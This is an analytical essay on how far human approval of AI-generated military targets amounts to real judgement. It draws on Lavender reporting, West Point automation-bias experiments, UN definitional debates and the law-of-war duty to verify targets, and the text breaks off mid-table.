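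To judge how carefully people checked the targets, one would have to know how many people reviewed each target and what they checked. The number of targets alone isn't enough. If a cell of twenty worked in two 12-hour shifts of ten, it would have 240 working hours a day, or about 14 minutes of one person's time for each of 1,000 targets. Central Command presumably had many more people, and planners had probably studied many of the fixed sites before the war. But 14 minutes would be very little if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to review the target.

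The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House committee in May that the operation was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the remaining task was to extend it to more than three million users. The number of strikes shows that the system works quickly, but to show that it works accurately, the Pentagon would have to compare what staff believed they were hitting with what they hit.

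An officer can look at a picture and see pipes, but a language model's written recommendation may combine thousands of reports, which makes it harder to check. In the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, doubts that people who double-check such work can catch every mistake. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants the law to require a readable explanation with every recommendation. An explanation would help if it identified the sources the officer should check, but a fluent one could make a wrong answer more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that some kinds of explanation increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

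### The revised American doctrine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had quietly approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April. The text is not public. According to the summary of Bloomberg's report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), existing procedures are based on a human operator starting each action, whereas the new text describes AI that starts some steps itself under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement.

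The official's assurance is compatible with the change, but the change can leave the approver knowing less. An officer who sent a drone to look for launchers knows why the search began and what would count against a match. If software detects a vehicle, starts tracking it and requests more pictures, the officer gets involved once the search is under way and sees mainly the evidence that the software looked for. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a product that would make this sequence even faster. An officer must still approve a strike, but the approval covers less of the reasoning that led to it.

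### Lavender

Israel's Lavender is more controversial because it proposes people as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample check that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

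The Israeli military rejected this account. According to a summary in The Cove, it acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that such systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and that the published figures were baseless. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

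If Abraham's sources were right, what reviewers checked was as serious a problem as how briefly they checked it. Confirming that a target is a man catches cases where the system has wrongly picked a woman, but not cases where it has mistaken a male civilian for a militant. Spending ten minutes on that check would not improve it. A longer review was not obviously impossible either. Half an hour for each of 37,000 people comes to 18,500 hours, which fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days.

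If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human judgement came earlier, when commanders decided how much confidence to require. Suppose a strict threshold produces 10,000 names, of which 300 are wrong, and a looser one produces 30,000, of which 3,000 are wrong. A commander who chooses the looser threshold gives the reviewers ten times as many errors to catch. The commander has decided in advance about a whole class of people, even though someone else will later approve each name.

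The Cove article argues that the dispute over numbers doesn't affect the main lesson, that an army using such recommendations on a large scale needs a written procedure for how humans exercise their authority. The article is right that a procedure is needed, but the difference between 20 and 200 seconds matters a good deal in judging the reviewers, because in 200 seconds a person could at least open the file and look for a second source.

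### How much an imperfect review achieves

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong, the error rate that Abraham reported. A reviewer catches 3 of the 10 and rejects no correct ones. The reviewer therefore approves 97 strikes, of which 7, or about 7.2 per cent, are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review. The reviewer has prevented three wrongful strikes, which matters enormously to the people who would have been hit, but has still approved most of the system's errors.

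More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The share of approved strikes that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

| Reviewer of 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong | Approved | Wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|
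| Approves everything | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Catches 3 errors, rejects nothing correct | 97 | 7 (7.2%) |
| Rejects 30 at random | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Catches 8 errors, rejects 9 correct ones | 83 | 2 (2.4%) |

The third reviewer in the table rejects ten times as many recommendations as the second, but does so at random. Random refusals remove good and bad recommendations in equal proportion, so they don't make an approved strike any more likely to be right. An auditor might still take the higher rejection rate as a sign of independence, so armies would need to know which recommendations their reviewers reject, as well as how many.

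A second reviewer helps only if they notice things the first one missed. If the second reviewer independently catches 30 per cent of the remaining errors, about 4.9 wrong strikes remain on average out of 94.9, or 5.2 per cent. If both reviewers are misled by the same picture and make the same mistake, all seven wrong strikes remain.

Staff working without the software also make mistakes. If they would have misidentified 15 targets in 100, an error rate of 7.2 per cent is a clear improvement. But if the software also lets them consider 1,000 recommendations in the time they once needed for 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from 15 to 70. The system's defenders and critics can then both be right, because each strike is safer but more civilians are dying.

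### Experiments on automation bias

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for this bias in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in a nine-country survey in 2022.

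Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and with some features partly or fully hidden. They first answered on their own, and in most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

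In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time (20 of 516), and the public 9 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was correct, since 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and had AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which gives roughly 519. Rounds with wrong advice therefore give a more useful comparison. In those rounds, the predicted rates of switching to a wrong answer are 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, age and sex. Because the task had only two possible answers, each of these switches means that wrong advice led someone to abandon a correct answer.

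The cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether anyone had tested the source. Across all kinds of adviser, the cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the source was thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished the two. This is encouraging for armies that are willing to tell their officers how well a system performed in tests.

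Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups ignored correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. However, they counted anyone who didn't switch answers as ignoring the advice, and the totals suggest that this includes many people whose first answer already agreed with it. They also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The figure therefore doesn't show that cadets would reject nearly half of a system's correct targets.

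The experiment's results may not carry over to combat, for several reasons. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the officer in version B sees "launcher" before looking at the picture. The advice was wrong about half the time, but a real system might be right nine times in ten, and a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey, without exhaustion or a superior waiting for an answer, but they also had no colleagues to consult and no video to replay. The comparison can't isolate the effect of military training either, because the cadets knew more about AI and took the test three years later, though the researchers doubt that the delay matters. I expect error rates in combat to be higher where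 the recommendation comes first and time is short, but the study can't show how much higher.

The study also covers only one kind of error, acting on wrong advice. Another is failing to act because a machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Students with an automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without one missed about 3 per cent. An officer who watches only the vehicles that software has boxed could overlook a school bus behind them in the same way. In the researchers' follow-up experiment, published in 2000, students made fewer errors of both kinds if they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability that people know about beforehand can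 therefore improve their decisions as well as help to assign blame afterwards.

### When approval is a real decision

Officials often promise human oversight without defining it, and the military scholar Paul Lushenko told Small Wars Journal (2026) that it is difficult to define. One workable test is whether the approver could have reached a different decision for good reasons and had it carried out. To do that, the approver needs time, information, competence and freedom to refuse.

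An approver needs enough time and information to make the check that could change the decision. If replaying the video takes two minutes, an officer with 20 seconds can't make that check, however alert. An officer who has ten minutes but only a single still picture to look at is hardly better off. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress to require enough time and enough information in a letter whose signatories include a former general counsel of the US Army.

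At least some of the information must come from outside the recommendation. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. The rule would improve on a second look at the same screen, but it needs to define such a source carefully. A drone's camera isn't AI, but if software chose the frame, the frame isn't independent of the software's mistake. A scout's report or a radar trace of the rockets would be independent of it.

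Competence means knowing both what a launcher looks like and how this system tends to fail. The officer in version B might be excellent at recognising vehicles and still not know that the profile confuses pipes with rocket tubes. Somebody has to give the officer the test results, so the people who trained the officer may be at fault if the officer lacks this competence.

An officer may have the formal power to refuse a recommendation but a strong reason not to use it, for example if approving takes one click while refusing requires a written explanation to a colonel who wants more targets. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if an army instructs its staff, through standing procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the instruction and not from an operator's bias.

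Armies could test whether these conditions hold by occasionally inserting a recommendation they know to be wrong, with safeguards to prevent a strike, and seeing whether the reviewer catches it. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to luggage scans. If reviewers regularly miss the planted errors, their commanders know that the approval step isn't working and can't later rely on it as proof of careful judgement. The officer may still bear some responsibility for a careless approval, and could face criminal liability in some cases, but an approval that met none of the four conditions is very weak evidence of the officer's own judgement.

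### The Australian argument about ninety seconds

An article in The Cove describes what approval can feel like without these conditions. At 2.47 in the morning, an Australian commander receives a recommendation from a model supplied by an allied country. Allied intelligence staff whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

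The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, improvises a question for the allied intelligence staff, and authorises the strike, which goes well. The writer complains that the commander had to invent the procedure on the spot. Australia's March 2026 policy on defence AI sets out principles, but no published doctrine explains how a commander should apply them to an AI recommendation in the time available.

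The law still requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and it holds them to the standard of what a reasonable commander would have done. But there is no agreed account of what a reasonable commander checks when the evidence comes from a model that somebody else built. American law has a similar gap. It makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions without explicitly limiting where AI may contribute to them, according to CNN.

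The writer offers five draft procedures for units to adapt. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence, the name of the model and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. Staff would flag recommendations from models with suspect training data. A second person would have to approve the riskier strikes. The legal officer would work through five set questions. The unit would review AI-derived strikes afterwards and keep a record of the model and the evidence.

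The most useful of these is the legal officer's first question, whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The flag is weaker because it changes the paperwork and the later review but doesn't stop the strike. The procedures also use up the time they are supposed to protect. If reading out the recommendation takes 15 seconds and each legal question takes 10, the commander has 25 seconds left for everything else, including the second approver.

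But in the writer's scenario, staff had been studying the target for sixteen hours. They could have answered most of the questions about the model, its data and the allied rules well before 2.47, leaving the commander to check only what had changed. A unit that prepares this way could use ninety seconds sensibly. If the target is new and the commander has no independent evidence, ninety seconds will not be enough, whatever the script, and the better procedure is to refuse, an option the writer reminds readers of at the end.

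### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, heard these concerns on 16 September 2026. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists Joseph Chapa, the former Air Force ethics official, and one witness each from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the Institute for Innovative Governance. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI does more of the work of identifying targets and leaves people less time to intervene.

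A joint statement in the hearing record, which Amnesty International USA published, goes further. Its signatories argue that AI recommendations appear objective and can displace the checks people would otherwise make, turning human review into a rubber stamp. They say a decision to kill must never be reduced to accepting or rejecting what a system proposes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), a June submission to the United Nations, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

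The rubber-stamp argument is strong where reviewers have only seconds and no other evidence. The cadets' results suggest that rubber-stamping is not inevitable, since most of them kept their correct answers when the AI was wrong, though they had the advantage of answering first. A moratorium would remove the software's errors and slow the strikes, and slower strikes may be the larger benefit for civilians. But tired people would still make errors with old maps, and the moratorium would forbid helpful uses of software, such as warning an officer that a proposed target is near a hospital.

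Some members of Congress prefer to regulate the approval. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, House legislators want governance rules that cover decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons. Such rules would cover version B, which the Pentagon's weapons directive does not. They would do the most good if they required armies to measure how many wrong recommendations their reviewers catch, because the reviewer who approves all 100 recommendations would satisfy a rule that required only human approval.

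## Arrangements that mix advance authorisation and live approval

Many weapons fit neither version of the launcher case exactly. An operator may choose the target and leave the rest to a missile, or approve an attack that a drone then finishes out of radio contact. To work out who decided what, it helps to ask who last judged the particular target, what that person knew, and whether they could still have stopped the attack. A label such as "semi-autonomous" is a poor guide to this. The usual answers for five common arrangements follow, though small design changes can alter them.

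| Arrangement | Who last judged this target | On what information | Could they still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human picks the target and a missile homes in on it | The operator | What they knew before firing | Only if the missile has a data link |
| A supervisor can veto the attack | The supervisor, if they looked in time | A few seconds of live video | Yes, until the window closes |
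| An officer approves a whole list | Often the analyst who prepared the file | Intelligence that may be days old | Only by getting the target off the list before launch |
| An operator approves, then loses the radio link | The operator | Video up to the moment the link failed | No |
| A human approves a plan that assigns weapons to targets | Whoever checked the target before it entered the plan | That person's own evidence | Only if the software waits for them |

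The person who authorises an attack sometimes answers for it even when someone else is the last to judge the target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The men with the scopes were presumably the last to look at the target, but Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

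### Homing missiles

Some guided bombs fly to stored coordinates. Others have a seeker, a sensor in the nose that finds the target and corrects the aim, and some seekers find the target only after launch. According to a US paper quoted by Sari, operators generally fire such a weapon when they expect it to lock on to the target they intend to hit. The operator is therefore also predicting that the seeker won't lock on to something else that looks similar.

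Suppose an operator sees a launcher beside the bridge and fires a missile whose seeker switches on a kilometre from the target. If the pipe lorry has meanwhile pulled up behind the launcher, the missile may lock on to the lorry, which nobody has assessed as a target. The risk grows with the area the seeker may search. If the operator lets the missile attack any launcher within ten kilometres, it works much like the loitering munition in version A, even though its hardware has not changed.

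Users can also change a weapon's settings to let it select from more targets. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that can learn before a strike to recognise types of target. Its users set a policy on whether it may attack secondary targets. If they allow this, the weapon may hit something other than the primary target the operator chose.

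### Veto windows

With a veto window, an attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. Suppose a weapon proposes 20 attacks and its supervisor is busy with something else during five of them. Those five would wait under live approval, but with a veto window they go ahead on the commander's general authorisation alone. The supervisor attended to the other 15, so human supervision varied even though the weapon and its label stayed the same.

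The supervisor also has less time than the window suggests. Suppose the munition warns the supervisor ten seconds before it dives. If the video takes a second to arrive and an abort order takes another second to reach the munition, the supervisor has eight seconds to notice that the target is drainage pipes. If five munitions find something at once, the supervisor has 1.6 seconds for each.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in a 2026 policy paper that supervision of this kind becomes rubber-stamping in real operations. One of its examples is the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. After the first, the Army had put launchers on standby so that a human would have to take a deliberate step before they fired. The tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status as a preparation, and the order triggered an automatic engagement. A human had formally taken the last step, but without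 deciding to fire.

### Approval of a whole list

NATO commanders approve deliberate targets as a prioritised list, which they pass down to the air, land and sea commands. Once an analyst has identified a building as a headquarters in a file, perhaps no one examines the evidence closely again until a crew positively identifies the target just before firing.

Even a very good list will probably contain mistakes. If each of 100 entries has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. A commander can reasonably trust each entry and still expect about two to be wrong. Approving the list therefore means accepting an error rate, much as senior officials do when they approve a munition for use.

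A commander who spends an hour on the list has 36 seconds per entry, enough to question a few odd ones but not to investigate every entry. That may be reasonable if analysts had days to prepare the files and the crews will look at the targets again. It is much less reasonable if software wrote the files overnight and the bombs will fly to stored coordinates, because those 36 seconds may then be the only time a person spends considering a target.

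### Approval followed by a lost radio link

Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could still pursue the operator's selected target if the link failed. According to Just Security, operators otherwise largely piloted these munitions and gave up control only for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could continue without a signal and use their cameras to identify and prioritise targets.

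A drone that can only follow the chosen vehicle carries out the operator's decision, but one that can prioritise may make a new decision. This matters less at a military airfield, where the nearest alternative to one military aircraft is usually another, but it could matter a great deal on the valley road. The operator might approve an attack on a launcher, after which the enemy jams the link and the launcher disappears behind a barn just as the pipe lorry comes out on the other side. A drone that looks for the closest match may then attack the lorry, while one that breaks off whenever it loses sight of its target would not.

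Whoever chose between those two rules gave an advance authorisation, even if the army describes the drone as operator-controlled. Armies expect jamming, so they can't treat its effects as bad luck. An operator needs to know which rule applies to fully understand what they are approving.

### Approval of a plan

Software can also match weapons to targets. An officer might see six launchers on a map, with a weapon assigned to each, and approve the whole plan. If people have already checked each launcher individually, those checks still apply, but the choice of weapon affects who else gets hurt.

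Suppose the software assigns a small guided missile to attack a launcher beside a farmhouse, but the missile fails and the software substitutes a salvo of unguided rockets. A human has judged that the target is a launcher, but nobody has judged the danger those rockets pose to the family in the house. Sari notes that choosing weapons and estimating civilian harm are real decisions, but they concern the means and effects of an attack rather than its target. We therefore need to ask whether anyone judged this attack as well as this target.

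The officer's approval covers even less if the software may replace targets too. If a targeted launcher drives off and the software redirects the missile to another vehicle, the officer has in effect authorised attacks on a category of targets in advance. Requiring the officer to approve every change would prevent this but cause some delay.

Existing categories do not fit such software well. The US company Scale AI has described "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where this would fall among the Pentagon's definitions.

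### When an approval contains less judgement

Two invented examples from earlier in this account show that approval can give false comfort. With four launchers and 20 lorries in the valley, the munition in version A had about a 5 per cent chance of killing a lorry driver. For the reviewer who caught three of ten errors, 7.2 per cent of the approved strikes were wrong. On those figures, an attack that nobody approved individually was less likely to hit a civilian than a strike that a human had approved.

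The commander in version A, whose staff studied the road before setting the limits, may also have thought harder than a reviewer who only confirms that a target is a man. The comparison of error rates is reversed on a road busy with lorries.

Weapons labelled autonomous can involve more human judgement than people assume. The designers and users of the Harpy decide which radar signals count as hostile and how closely a signal must match, and the munition breaks off its attack if the radar stops emitting. But a low error rate doesn't show that anyone judged the particular target. If a Harpy hits the wrong radar, nobody will have made a decision about that radar, so investigators would have to examine the signal library and the reasons for searching that area.

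### The dispute over "identify, select and engage"

Diplomats in a UN Group of Governmental Experts have debated which of these arrangements count as autonomous. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its chair revised the draft, called a "rolling text", as the talks went on.

The June 2026 version covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. Identifying usually means scanning an area and matching what is there to a target profile. Selecting, if it is a separate step, means choosing which match to attack, if any. Engaging means using force. The munition in version A does all three. In version B, the software identifies the lorry, the officer selects it and a missile engages it.

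The wording changed repeatedly. In 2019 the group joined the three functions with "or", and a November 2024 draft had "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", reasoning that "select" already included it. That September, delegates discussed new wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), restored "identify". Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the debates, from detecting an object to deciding that it is a lawful target, which helps explain why agreement was so difficult.

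Supporters of "and" feared that a looser definition would cover homing missiles and other weapons that armies already use lawfully. Their opponents feared that a state could build a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself, add a person who clicks "approve" every time, and say that this person does the selecting. The weapon would then count as performing only two of the three functions by itself and fall outside the definition.

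Under the June text, a weapon can still count as autonomous if a human sets the category of target beforehand, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". As under the Pentagon's directive, a munition sent after any launcher in the valley is therefore autonomous, while one sent after four particular launchers is not. A United Nations transcript of the final session shows that Nigeria supported adding "specific" before "group" as well. Without it, a state might have argued that all the launchers in the valley were a group.

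Sari answers the rubber-stamp objection by returning to "select and engage" and reading "select" broadly, to cover everything from finding candidates to approving one. A final click is then only a small part of selection, so a state can't use it to claim that a human selected the target. He doesn't think going back to "or" would help, because if humans really do all the identifying or all the selecting, they have in effect chosen the target beforehand, and the exclusion applies anyway.

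He is right to look at how humans and machines divide the work, but his wording alone doesn't close the loophole. The person who clicks has still intervened and, on paper, has determined the specific target, so a state could rely on the exclusion instead. To prevent that, "determine" would have to require a real decision by someone with the time, information, competence and freedom to refuse.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC (2026) had earlier urged delegates not to weaken or narrow the definition. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do rather than what its designers intended. He understood a specific group of targets to be one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a formation they identified.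 Critics of rubber-stamping can use the word "themselves" to argue that an officer who accepts a list from software has determined very little.

The UN wording emphasises capability, whereas the Pentagon classifies a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use. Anduril's Altius is hard to classify under the UN wording. It may be able to attack alone, which would bring it within the definition, but its operator determines each target, which would exclude it. The chair said the provisions should be read together but did not explain which should prevail in such a case.

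Delegates also disagreed about timing. In another United Nations transcript, one delegate objects to adding "the moment of engagement" to the exclusion, arguing that the essential question is who determines the target, not when. This argument suits a homing missile that hits within seconds better than a drone that searches again after losing its link, since the vehicle the drone finds may not be the one the operator chose.

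None of this forbids advance authorisation. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it allows autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has already authorised. The definition isn't part of any treaty, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that November's review conference gave no mandate to negotiate one.

### The five-second proposal

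ARI instead wants the US Congress to pass a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt, which is sensible because an officer facing four incoming missiles may have only four seconds for each.

The five seconds come from research on how quickly people understand a situation. ARI writes that people can't build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It cites a laboratory study of automated driving and a Canadian report on telling friend from foe. The driving study is weak support for a rule about targeting, because a driver has to work out where other cars are and what they are doing, while an officer has to identify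 a vehicle, perhaps from a poor picture and after its owner has tried to disguise it.

The five-second figure also conflicts with ARI's own argument that the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, because the operator can't process a recommendation and override it in time. ARI replies, in effect, that five seconds is a bare minimum, and concedes that operators also need training, a well-designed screen and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

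The proposal leaves open what happens when the five seconds run out. ARI presents the proposal as keeping a human in the loop, which implies that nothing happens without approval. But ARI also describes the five seconds as a chance to intervene, which would fit a veto window. If Congress meant a veto, a distracted supervisor could comply with the law by doing nothing. The law would also have to specify whether each target gets its own five seconds. Reviewing 100 targets for five seconds each would take 8 minutes and 20 seconds, whereas showing all 100 on one screen for five seconds would allow an average of a twentieth of a second per target.

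Waivers would matter most where communications fail. ARI says the military case for autonomy is strongest there, but so is the risk of unintended attacks, because nobody can recall the weapon. An operator can't use a decision window without a link, so commanders expecting jamming would need a waiver for every weapon like the one in version A. The paper sets no deadline for notifying Congress and no limit on how long a waiver lasts. If waivers became routine, the rule would have little effect in the cases that worry ARI most.

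Still, the rule would make live approval the default and require a commander to decide openly to do without it. An investigator could then find out who made that decision. But armies might come to treat five seconds as enough. The 20-second reviews that Abraham's sources described in Gaza were four times that long, so they would pass.

A better minimum would depend on the check the operator has to make, such as replaying the video. Before a unit receives the system, testers can measure how long that check takes. ARI's other main proposal would help by requiring suppliers to document a system's known failures and unsuitable uses before they win a contract. An operator with only a few seconds would then at least know to look for pipes.

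## How long a legal judgement made in advance stays valid

The commander in version A of the launcher case signed the order at 1345, and the munition could attack until 1600. If a lorry entered the valley at 1550, any attack on it would rest on a judgement the commander had made two hours earlier, without seeing the lorry. The law of war sets no expiry time for such a judgement, but it requires attackers to make certain checks. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can finish those checks before activating a weapon that finds its own targets.

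### The attacker's duties

The rule of distinction, one of three main rules for attackers in Additional Protocol I, allows them to attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher nearly always qualifies because of what it is, but a civilian lorry that the enemy has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front qualifies only while the enemy is using it that way.

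The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The law therefore judges attackers on what they could foresee rather than on what happened.

The third rule, on precautions, is in Article 57. Attackers must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. Above all, under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. Lawyers call this target verification. According to Sari, it is also part of customary law, so it binds states that never joined the protocol.

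### Who must verify a target, and how thoroughly

When states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most states now take a broader view. The British military manual applies the duties to everyone from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, if they have some discretion over the attack. On that test, the duty in version A falls on the brigade commander, the staff who planned the search, and the operator, who could have declined to activate the munition. In version B it falls mainly on the officer who approved the strike.

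States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. An early draft would have required attackers to ensure that they had identified targets correctly, but Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the conference agreed to require only what was feasible. An honest mistake after careful checks therefore doesn't breach the duty. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their existing information is, and how much danger troops would face in gathering more. A brigade with three idle drones must therefore do more checking than a brigade whose only drone is protecting a retreat.

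States also differ on how much doubt an attacker may accept. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain requires an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat them as one only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is wrong to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would achieve and how serious a mistake would be.

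There is more agreement that the information must be current. The British manual requires planners to keep reviewing their target lists, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals say that putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete its verification. Planners can review a list of known buildings each morning, but the commander in version A had no list of vehicles to review, only a description of a launcher.

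### The ICRC's case for finishing the assessment before activation

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that machines may perform technical tasks, but only humans may determine that an attack is lawful. Whether an object is a military objective often depends on its context, which a general target profile can't fully capture. Since an autonomous weapon needs no human decision after activation, its user must assess beforehand the legality of every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The user must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee.

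This argument fits the view that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, defends that view by analogy with mines. An active weapon directly endangers anything in the area that fits its target profile, even before its sensors find the target. On a rival view, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. A commander could then argue that the attack had not begun at 1345, so there was no duty to verify anything.

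The ICRC accepts that nobody could assess every possible strike unless the weapon were strictly limited. It therefore wants a treaty that lets autonomous weapons strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in places without civilians or civilian objects. The treaty would also limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and require supervision where feasible. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a soldier can surrender or fall wounded seconds before a strike. In August 2026, the ICRC repeated its proposals on people and military objects.

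In one of the ICRC's examples, which is close to version A, a user activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC calls this an indiscriminate attack, which the protocol forbids. The attack in version A might not count as indiscriminate, because the commander's staff had watched the road for ninety minutes and seen no civilian traffic. It would count as indiscriminate if the commander had known that lorries used the road every afternoon.

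### Sari's case for verifying the actual target

Sari disagrees with the ICRC about when users can complete verification. The treaty requires them to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular people or objects. In his example, a user can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the thing on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The case didn't involve autonomous weapons, but it supports his point that a general belief about a place or category is not enough.

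If the duty concerns a particular vehicle, nobody can finish verifying it before anyone or anything has found the vehicle. Sari divides the work into four elements:

- **Information gathering** means collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Reliability assessment** means deciding how far to trust that evidence.
- **Legal characterisation** means deciding whether the target meets the legal definition of a military objective.
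- **Individuation** means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the evidence describes.

Sari then applies these elements to two simplified systems. One is modelled on the radar-hunting Harpy. The other is based on the SPICE-250 but is more autonomous. An operator assigns the standard SPICE-250 a particular target, whereas Sari's version searches an area for two kinds of vehicle, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, and chooses among those it finds.

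| Element | Harpy-type system | SPICE-type system |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People study enemy radars and the area; the weapon detects signals | People study the target types and the area; the weapon searches for vehicles |
| Reliability assessment | People set how close a match must be; the weapon compares each signal with its library | People set how close a match must be; the weapon compares each vehicle with features it has learned |
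| Legal characterisation | People decide in advance that the hostile radars are lawful targets | People decide in advance for each type of vehicle |
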